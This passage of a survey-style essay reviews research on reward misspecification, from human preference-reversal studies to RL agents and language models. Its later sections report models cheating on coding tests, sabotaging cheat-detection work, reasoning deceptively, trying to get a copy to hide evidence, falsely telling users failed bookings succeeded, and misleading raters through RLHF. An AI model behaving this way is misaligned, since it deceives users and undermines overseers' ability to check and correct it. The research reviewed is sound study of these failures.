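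People do the same in the laboratory. Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, offered 36 people real rewards, and 34 switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as both came closer. But later experiments with money often found much weaker effects. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, followed about 100 students for several weeks. The students were nearly consistent about when to receive money, but they put off more tedious work when they chose on the day than when they chose in advance. This makes sense because a student who receives $20 today can spend it later, but the work is unpleasant as soon as it starts. Choices about money may therefore be a poor test of how people discount pleasure and pain.

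### Repeating what worked, or planning

An agent can learn from rewards by repeating whatever it did before they arrived, or by working out how its actions lead to them. The two methods usually lead to the same choice. In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011), Nathaniel Daw, Samuel Gershman and colleagues designed a two-step task in which the methods lead to different choices.

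The player first picks one of two symbols. The left symbol leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and a red screen 30% of the time, and the right symbol does the opposite. On the second screen, the player picks again and may win money. The chances of winning change slowly during the game.

Suppose a player picks left, unexpectedly lands on the red screen, and wins. A player who repeats rewarded choices will pick left again, while one who plans will switch to right, because right leads to the red screen more often. The player who repeats ignores how the first choice led to the win, but still gives that choice credit for a reward that came later, so repeating is not short-sighted in the sense of γ = 0.

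Over about 200 rounds, the 17 players mixed repetition with planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would for a pure repeater, but this effect was weaker after an unusual transition. On a scale from 0 for pure repetition to 1 for pure planning, the median player scored about 0.4. Claire Gillan and colleagues (2016) found the same mixture in more than 1,400 people online, and those with more compulsive symptoms planned less.

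Some of the apparent repetition may come from confusion about the rules. In *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task*, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) gave players a fuller explanation, with a story about why each first choice led where it did. The players then behaved almost entirely as if they were planning. Feher da Silva and Hare also showed that a player who plans with a mistaken idea of the game can look like someone mixing the two strategies. The finding that people mix the two is easy to reproduce, but these results put its explanation in doubt.

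### Giving reasons for a preference

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams. Trained tasters had already ranked the jams for the magazine *Consumer Reports*, and the five came from across that ranking. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before they rated it, while the rest wrote about something unrelated. The average correlation between students' ratings and the trained tasters' rankings was 0.55 for students who had not analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had.

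Wilson and Schooler thought that people often don't know why they like something. If they have to give reasons, they come up with ones that are easy to put into words, such as a jam's chunkiness, and then adjust their preference to fit. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, cites similar research and adds that paying attention to a pleasant feeling may weaken it, as Sidgwick feared.

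A student who disagrees with experts about jam is not obviously making a mistake, since students buy jam to please themselves. In a follow-up published in 1993, Wilson and his colleagues therefore let students choose a poster to take home and telephoned them a few weeks later. Those who had given reasons before choosing were less satisfied with their posters. The students' own later opinion is better evidence of a bad choice than disagreement with experts.

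The effect also depends on the kind of judgment. In *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (2000), John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement but better at estimating lengths of coastline. Giving reasons may help when the important facts are easy to state, as they often are in geography, and hurt when they are not.

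None of this supports the stronger claim, popular in the 2000s, that people make better complex choices when they are distracted and let the unconscious decide. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested that claim with 399 people and found no benefit from distraction. Their analysis of earlier studies suggested that positive results came mostly from small samples. The jam study was also small, so its correlations are probably imprecise.

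### Memories that leave out how long pain lasted

Looking back on an experience is another way to correct an impression formed at the time, but it can also introduce a mistake, as Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) showed in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. In one trial, 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 22 chose the longer one.

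The longer trial includes all the pain of the shorter one, plus more. Kahneman's explanation, the peak–end rule, is that people remember pain as roughly the average of its worst and last moments. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and 6 for the extra half-minute. Total pain, measured as intensity times minutes, rises from 8 to 11, but the average of the peak and the end falls from 8 to 7.

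Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found the same pattern in hospital. In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, 154 people having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, rated their pain every minute. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Patients' later ratings of the total pain correlated at 0.67 with the average of their peak and final pain, and at only 0.03 with the duration.

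Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman (2003) ran a randomised trial with 682 patients to test whether a gentler ending changes the memory of a procedure, which a correlation cannot show. For half the patients, the doctor briefly left the tip of the tube in place at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, against 4.9 for the others. The difference is modest and much smaller than the first studies might suggest.

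A meta-analysis of 174 results by Balca Alaybek and colleagues (2022) found an average correlation of about 0.58 between people's later ratings of an experience and how they felt at its peak and end. Duration had much less influence. However, the average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well, so people may not be relying on the peak and end in particular. The peak-end rule also does less well for long and varied experiences. When Simon Kemp and colleagues (2008) had students report their happiness by text message during a holiday, the peak and end were not especially good predictors of how happy the students later remembered being.

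Neglect of duration matters for any method that relies on ratings given after outcomes, because raters who have seen everything, including the extra half-minute in the water, may still leave most of it out of their ratings.

### Judging which choice was better

In all these experiments, researchers change one signal and see whether behaviour changes with it. This is good evidence about what drives a choice. To call the choice a mistake, they also need a standard that the experiments don't provide.

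It makes sense to judge the card players by their winnings, since the point of the game is to win money. The two-step task has the same aim, but Wouter Kool, Fiery Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated it and found that planners earn hardly more than repeaters, so a player who finds planning tiring could reasonably skip it. The hyperbolic discounting formula describes a person who prefers the 100 at one time and the 50 at another, but it doesn't determine which preference the person should follow. Sidgwick would favor the earlier, calmer preference, while a Cyrenaic would favor whichever one the person has now.

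Two plausible standards for judging the longer procedure in the colonoscopy trial conflict. Patients who had it felt more total discomfort, so by Bentham's calculation of their pain alone they were worse off. But over the following years they were somewhat more likely to return for another examination, with odds about 1.4 times as high, and a repeat examination can find cancer early. A patient who returned only because the extra minutes made the procedure seem less unpleasant in memory may have good reason to be glad of that mistake.

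## Experiments with agents given the wrong reward

It is usually easier to judge whether a trained agent has failed than whether a patient who remembers a painful examination as less painful than it was has made a mistake, because the agent's designer had a task in mind before training began. But the task is often hard to measure, so the designer rewards a proxy, which is something easier to measure that tends to go with doing the task well. An agent can then become very good at earning the proxy while doing the task badly.

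### A bicycle and a boat

In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, an article for a Danish physics magazine, Randløv (1998) describes an agent that learned to balance on a simulated bicycle. At each step, the agent received the bicycle's tilt, the angle of the handlebars and how fast both were changing. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. It fell about 500 times on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

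This reward was sparse but correct, since a bicycle that never falls is balanced. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) report in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* that trouble began when the agent also had to ride to a goal. In their first experiments, which Klassen (2016) quotes in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

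Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four squares leading to a goal. Each step along the row has a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for moving forward raises the reward for a forward step to 2, while a backward step stays at −1, so a step forward and a step back add up to 1. An agent that weights future rewards as heavily as immediate ones will therefore get more reward by moving back and forth forever than by collecting the 100 and stopping.

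Potential-based shaping fixes this, here by subtracting 3 for every step back, so that the agent no longer gains reward by shuttling. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) trace some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lack this form.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race quickly. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

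DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which suggests the same repair as for the bicycle's bonus. But that repair only restores the best policy under the original reward. In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, the original reward, 100 for reaching the goal, was correct. The boat's score came from the targets, and the game did not directly reward progress around the course, so cancelling the effect of the targets would leave the agent with no reward for finishing. Someone would first have to write that reward, which is easy for a race but much harder for a helpful answer or a good recommendation.

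OpenAI's researchers suggested letting the agent imitate human players, having people rate its behaviour, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. They warned that an inferred reward could be wrong. An agent might learn from racing games that leaving the road brings only a small penalty, then apply this where leaving the road is dangerous.

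### Looking further ahead with the wrong reward

Short-sightedness may not explain why the bicycle went in circles. Klassen's row of squares, with the faulty bonus left in, offers a simple way to check this. From the last square, the agent can either step into the goal and stop or move back and forth forever.

| Discount factor | Return from entering the goal | Return from shuttling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
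| 0 | 100 | −1 | Goal |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49 | Goal |
| 0.999 | 100 | 499 | Shuttling |

The agent switches from riding straight to the goal to turning round at a discount factor (γ) of about 0.995. An agent with γ = 0 rides straight to the goal because each forward step immediately adds 2 to its reward and each backward step subtracts 1. Only an agent that gives substantial weight to rewards hundreds of steps away turns round.

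However, the short-sighted agent succeeds only because of the bonus. Without it, every step along the row gives a reward of −1 in either direction, and an agent with γ = 0 has no reason to prefer going forward. The same bonus misleads an agent that adds it up over many steps.

The boat probably needed some foresight to go wrong as it did, because to meet the targets just as they reappeared, it had to position itself for rewards that were not yet there. An agent with γ = 0 would still have steered for any target it was about to hit, but would not have planned the next lap. OpenAI did not test this. Farquhar and colleagues have since compared planning horizons directly, in a small simulated world where an agent can profit by blocking a camera.

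### Traffic, epidemics and insulin

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied such failures more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents on nine deliberately wrong rewards and measured the true reward separately. In simulations, agents drove cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules during a COVID-19 outbreak, or gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Others played the Atari game Riverraid.

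Some proxies counted the right things but gave too little weight to one of them, such as the penalty for changing lanes. Others substituted a measure that seemed to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of average commuting time. One proxy measured speed only near where cars joined the highway.

The main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks, in some environments by a factor of 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored lower on the true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. Pan and colleagues call these sudden drops phase transitions because the agents' behavior also changed noticeably.

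In the clearest case, the agent controls cars entering a busy highway. The city's goal is short commutes, but the reward is average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and let everyone else drive past.

An example with invented numbers shows why this earns a higher reward. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and each has 3 kilometres to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten travel at 25 metres per second and arrive in 120 seconds. If it stops, the other nine travel at 30 metres per second and arrive in 100 seconds. Average speed rises from 25 to 27 metres per second, even with the stopped car counted as zero. But if that car waits half an hour, the average commute rises from 120 seconds to at least 270.

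Pan and colleagues tried other ways of making agents more capable, each in one environment. In traffic, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy roughly unchanged. More testing for infection, which gave the COVID-19 agent better information, lowered its true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both rewards, then raised the proxy while lowering the true reward. Researchers have also seen the true reward rise and then fall when they optimise a learned reward model for too long.

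Choosing a proxy that usually rises and falls with the true reward helps, but it doesn't always prevent these problems. Although the most closely correlated pairs caused no trouble, agents exploited other proxies that still had a clear positive correlation with the true reward. The correlation describes behaviour already observed, and a more capable agent can find behaviour for which it no longer holds.

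The five failures are not equally convincing, because Pan and colleagues had to decide what the true reward was. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored worse on the true reward because that reward included a political penalty for imposing rules before people could see much illness. Many public health officials would prefer the larger network's policy.

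The insulin case is similar. The larger network reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the true reward was the cost of treatment. At the prices used in the study, an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. The larger network's plan cost more overall, which matters far more to a patient who is short of money than to one who isn't. The stopped car is a better example because hardly anyone would defend stopping.

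Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could catch such behaviour by comparing each agent with a smaller agent that people had checked. They reported results for three versions of this detector on five of the proxies. Each version did well on some proxies, but on at least one it ranked a bad agent above a good one more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These experiments show that several kinds of capability can make a wrong reward more harmful. It is reasonable to expect the same of foresight, but this is an inference from related cases, since none of the experiments varied the discount factor.

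### When a proxy cannot do harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be safe however an agent optimised it. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. In symbols, if J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards, there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

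If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and any change that raises the proxy leaves the true reward the same or higher.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the proxy assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen, it may score two options equally when their true values differ, but it never ranks the worse option higher. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, although cleaning those two is worth twice as much. Roughly, a designer can leave tasks out of the proxy if their combined value is no more than that of any single task that stays in.

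This holds only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can involve chance, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. A constant reward is safe because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

The condition is so strict because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. An agent that can adjust these frequencies by any small amount can exploit any difference in the weights.

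Suppose the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic and 1 for cleaning the kitchen, but the proxy reward is 1 for the attic and 0.9 for the kitchen. One robot cleans each room on 50% of days. Another cleans the attic on 40% of days and the kitchen on 60.5%.

| Robot | True reward per day | Proxy reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Attic 50%, kitchen 50% | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| Attic 40%, kitchen 60.5% | 1.005 | 0.9445 |

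The second robot is better, but the proxy ranks it lower. A smaller error in the value assigned to the kitchen would cause the same misranking, with smaller numbers. Considering only policies that score close to the best possible, or that are nearly deterministic, does not prevent this, because those policies can also vary by small amounts.

The example also shows that a proxy can count as "hackable" even when fully optimising it gives the designer exactly what they want. Moving from the second robot to the first loses only 0.005 a day, and an agent that fully optimised the proxy would clean both rooms every day. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a less demanding definition, which Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues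 proposed in 2024. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. By this definition the cleaning robot's proxy is not hackable, but the boat's is if the reference policy is ordinary human play, assuming that scores and progress go together in such play.

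A designer can also limit the agent to a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues claimed that some useful unhackable proxy then always exists. This claim fails if the list has only two policies and the true reward prefers one of them, because any proxy that tells them apart must either agree with the true reward or reverse its order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore adds a condition that rules out lists with too little variety.

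The same paper derives an impossibility result for agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. The result is similar to the one for proxies, except that a finite list of policies brings no guarantee. So a planner can go wrong by exploiting errors in its forecasts even when its reward is correct.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a learned reward is best used to train an agent in a controlled setting, and that people should check the agent's behaviour before using it. They also recommend limiting how hard the agent optimises. This advice is sensible whichever definition one prefers, but it depends on people recognising bad behaviour when they check.

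### Language models that cheat on tests

Language models that write code often get their reward from automatic tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for what the designer wants, which is a working program. A model can sometimes pass them without solving the problem.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents that described ways of cheating on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own model training that they knew could be cheated. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning was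 deceptive in about half of its answers.

Ordinary RLHF only partly corrected this. The model behaved well in conversations that resembled its RLHF training but still misbehaved in longer tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It cheated just as much but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. According to the researchers, a model that cheats against instructions learns to represent itself as a system that does bad things, and permission to cheat prevents this.

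These results suggest that a wrong reward can affect behavior beyond the task being rewarded. The tests measured only whether code passed, yet training on them changed how the model answered questions about itself. A shorter horizon might not have contained this effect, because it spread through what the model had learned rather than through rewards for later consequences. The researchers supplied the hints and chose the vulnerable tasks, so the study doesn't show how often reward hacking has such effects in normal training.

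Other models may respond differently. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to teach models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. When they trained models on examples of cheating instead, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried the cheating over to other problems much more readily.

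Cheating also makes it difficult to say what a model can do. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This measures ability and is unrelated to the discount factor. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In some cases, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

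| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR usually scores cheating as failure, but this may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Scoring them as successes rewards behaviour the tests were supposed to exclude. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

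The evaluation does not show why GPT-5.6 Sol cheats. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often it does. A model under test is not being trained on its score. Earlier training that rewarded passing tests is a plausible cause, especially given Anthropic's experiment, but METR lacked the evidence to establish it.

METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had avoided training on the model's written reasoning, since such training would have given the model an incentive to hide its intentions there. OpenAI also shared several incidents that its monitoring had caught, including some in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR would therefore not simply be relieved if a later model were caught cheating much less. The model might have improved, or further training might have taught it to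 avoid detection, and METR says an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot distinguish between the two.

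## Experiments that delay the rating until the outcome is known

A coding model gets its reward after the tests have run, but people usually rate a chatbot's advice at the end of the conversation, before they have acted on it. This is foresight feedback, because the rater has to predict how useful the advice will be. In hindsight feedback, the rater has already seen a real or simulated outcome.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that foresight feedback, which rates a chatbot before the outcome is known, gives it the wrong incentive. The chatbot can earn a better rating by giving more useful advice or just by raising the user's expectations. In one of their examples, a simulated customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see that option A has 8K and costs $1,860, option B costs $1,010 with no resolution listed, and option C has 8K and costs $1,438.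 A chatbot trained on immediate ratings tells the customer that B also has 8K, and the customer buys it. On the facts available, C is the best choice, but the false answer makes B seem to meet the customer's requirement for $428 less.

In the example of one now or three later, the overseer also rewarded a forecast by adding 2 to action B, but the agent could not change that forecast by what it said. A chatbot can persuade its overseer to give it a larger bonus. Potential-based shaping would subtract the bonus at the next step, but in RLHF the episode ends with the rating, so the chatbot keeps the bonus regardless of how the television turns out.

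### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Raters can also misjudge an answer because they lack the time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers already knew which answers were right, so they could count how often people approved a wrong one.

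| Task and reward used in training | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. After RLHF, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, and some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote for them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

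In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. The training program cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length, which left too little for the model to work out the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model did not see the passage at all.

They repeated one of the three experiments with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the cuts alone do not explain the original result. They did not repeat the part with human raters.

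*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that cutting long texts is common in training software and that real raters cannot check a long article in a few minutes either. The second point is a fair reason to withhold the passage from the reward model, but not from the model answering the questions. If a model can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, it can only improve its score by being more persuasive. The experiment is decent evidence of what happens under those conditions, but it doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result may be more reliable, since the cuts affected only about a third of the problems, but nobody has rerun it with full problem descriptions.

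Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They note that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users.

### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings

A chatbot often knows something about the user who will rate it, which is not usually true of paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

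In another setting, users talked about their problems as they might to a therapist. Some wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to give it. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such replies, the chatbot learned to identify them from clues in their background information, and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (unjustified agreement or praise) and toxic language mostly missed the change.

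Williams and colleagues then had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it began talking people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The chatbots learned all this with a horizon of only one or two steps. The short horizon did not prevent this because the misleading reward arrived immediately. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to show whether a longer horizon made the behaviour worse.

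All the users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with such ratings but not how common they are. The 2% result makes this limitation less serious, because a few users in a hundred would plausibly reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear.

A later rating would expose the false booking, since the traveller would find out at the airport. Williams and colleagues' chatbot also learned to agree with a user's political opinions. Delaying the rating might not discourage this, because the user may never have a reason to regret the conversation.

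### Letting the rater see a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in which raters see what the advice leads to before they rate it. They simulate the outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow and letting people suffer the results of bad advice would be unethical. The chatbot advises a customer, who then decides what to buy. A language model serves as a world model and predicts the result. The rater sees both the conversation and the predicted result, and training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

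Its justification rests on two ways of valuing a conversation. Let U(s) be the return the customer can expect if the true state of the world is s, given what they will do after the conversation. Then

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ p(s) × U(s),

where b(s) is the probability the customer gives to each state after talking to the chatbot, and p(s) is the probability the world model gives to it. The chatbot can change b(s) by talking. It cannot change p(s) if the world model never reads the conversation.

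Suppose a television has a 10% chance of having 8K. A customer who buys it gains 1 if it has 8K and loses 1 if it doesn't. An honest chatbot leaves the customer's estimate at 10%, while a dishonest one raises it to 90%.

| Chatbot's answer | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Does not buy | 0 | 0 |
| Dishonest | Buys | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Foresight feedback favours the dishonest answer, whereas hindsight feedback favours the honest one. Hindsight feedback can do this even when the world model is inaccurate. If the model put the chance of 8K at 40%, the dishonest answer would have a hindsight value of −0.2, still lower than the honest answer's.

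Liang and colleagues correctly conclude that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, but it can still exploit them. If the world model put the chance at 60%, the dishonest answer would have a hindsight value of 0.2, and training would favour it. A chatbot could learn to recommend whichever products the world model overrates, much as a planner can exploit errors in its own forecasts.

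Liang and colleagues also prove how much a rater can miss by seeing only part of the future. If the rater sees N steps of what follows, the comparison between two chatbots is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when N = 0, which is the case of standard RLHF. It falls to about 1.1 at 20 steps and 0.05 at 50. The limit covers only what happens after the rater stops watching. It assumes that the simulation is accurate and that the rater correctly adds up everything they saw.

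### Televisions, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method in three settings, where a chatbot helped customers choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. Each customer had a requirement and three options to choose from. Every option had a price and eight other features, though its description could omit some of these. The chatbot could see the full descriptions, but the customer had to ask about them.

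The measure of success, utility, is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they choose something that does not meet the requirement. If their choice meets the requirement, utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. In the earlier example, buying C at $1,438 scores 1, and buying A at $1,860 scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

The chatbots were two fairly small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and acted as judge. For each setting, the researchers collected 11,000 pairs of conversations in which the judge had picked the better of two chatbots, and trained on 10,000 of them. In the main version of hindsight feedback, the judge was told only whether the chosen option met the requirement.

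The results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task are below, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1. PPO trains against a reward model, while DPO (direct preference optimisation) adjusts the chatbot directly from the pairs.

| Training method | Feedback | Average rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
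| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, the chatbot earned almost perfect ratings while its customers did much worse than if they had bought nothing. In the restaurant and course settings, too, immediate satisfaction rose while utility fell. Hindsight feedback helped even when the small model simulated the outcomes. The simulation was easy, though, because the world model only had to establish whether a product had a certain feature. Predicting how a career or a medical treatment will turn out is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for outcomes that unfold in several stages.

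The training also had some effect outside the shop. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 on average before any training, 0.43 after standard RLHF and 0.50 after hindsight training. Its sycophancy score, where lower is better, was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after RLHF and 0.667 after hindsight training. The changes are small but all in the expected direction.

To check the simulated judge against people, the researchers showed each of ten pairs of conversations to 30 people. The majority agreed with the judge on every pair. This is limited evidence, because a judge that matched the majority 80% of the time would still match it on all ten pairs about one time in nine.

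### Two hundred people go shopping

In the study with people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online for the shopping task. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and the rest used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

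| Measure | Standard RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, although one helped them and the other left them worse off on average than if they had walked out of the shop. A developer who had only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. For the chatbot trained by standard RLHF, a person's immediate rating had no significant correlation with how well they did.

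The study covers one kind of decision in ten scenarios. Participants chose from a few fixed questions and read answers that the chatbots had generated beforehand, in a session that took about five minutes. They did not spend their own money or have to use the television afterward. The researchers told them what to look for, so one fact determined whether they had chosen well. The later rating might be less reliable for someone who is still working out what they want.

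### Later work on what the chatbots had learned

A chatbot that wrongly says a television has 8K may be confused, or it may make the claim without regard to whether it is true. To test this, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, asked the chatbots from the earlier study about a feature of the cheapest product and varied what the product description said about it. When the description did not mention the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When the description said the feature was absent, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

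The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to the answers to a multiple-choice question. This measure is rough, but it suggested that RLHF had changed the model's claims more than its beliefs. Better information about the products would therefore not have fixed the problem.

The most harmful tactic after RLHF was paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before RLHF, conversations with paltering had a utility 0.49 lower than otherwise similar ones. Afterwards, the difference was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for unsupported claims. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because a language model decided which conversations contained paltering, and people doing the same kind of labelling often disagreed with one another. But if the pattern is right, a filter that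 only checks whether each statement is true would miss the most harmful conversations.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on what real users say after its replies. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and complains. The model is given the complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its original reply. Words that become less likely probably contributed to the mistake, so training can target them rather than rely on a single rating for the whole reply.

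This avoids errors in a simulated future, but a user's next message usually comes too soon to show how the advice turned out. It can show that a reply was too long or that a program crashed. But the traveller with the imaginary booking would say thank you, not yet knowing that the booking didn't exist.

### What raters can miss in hindsight

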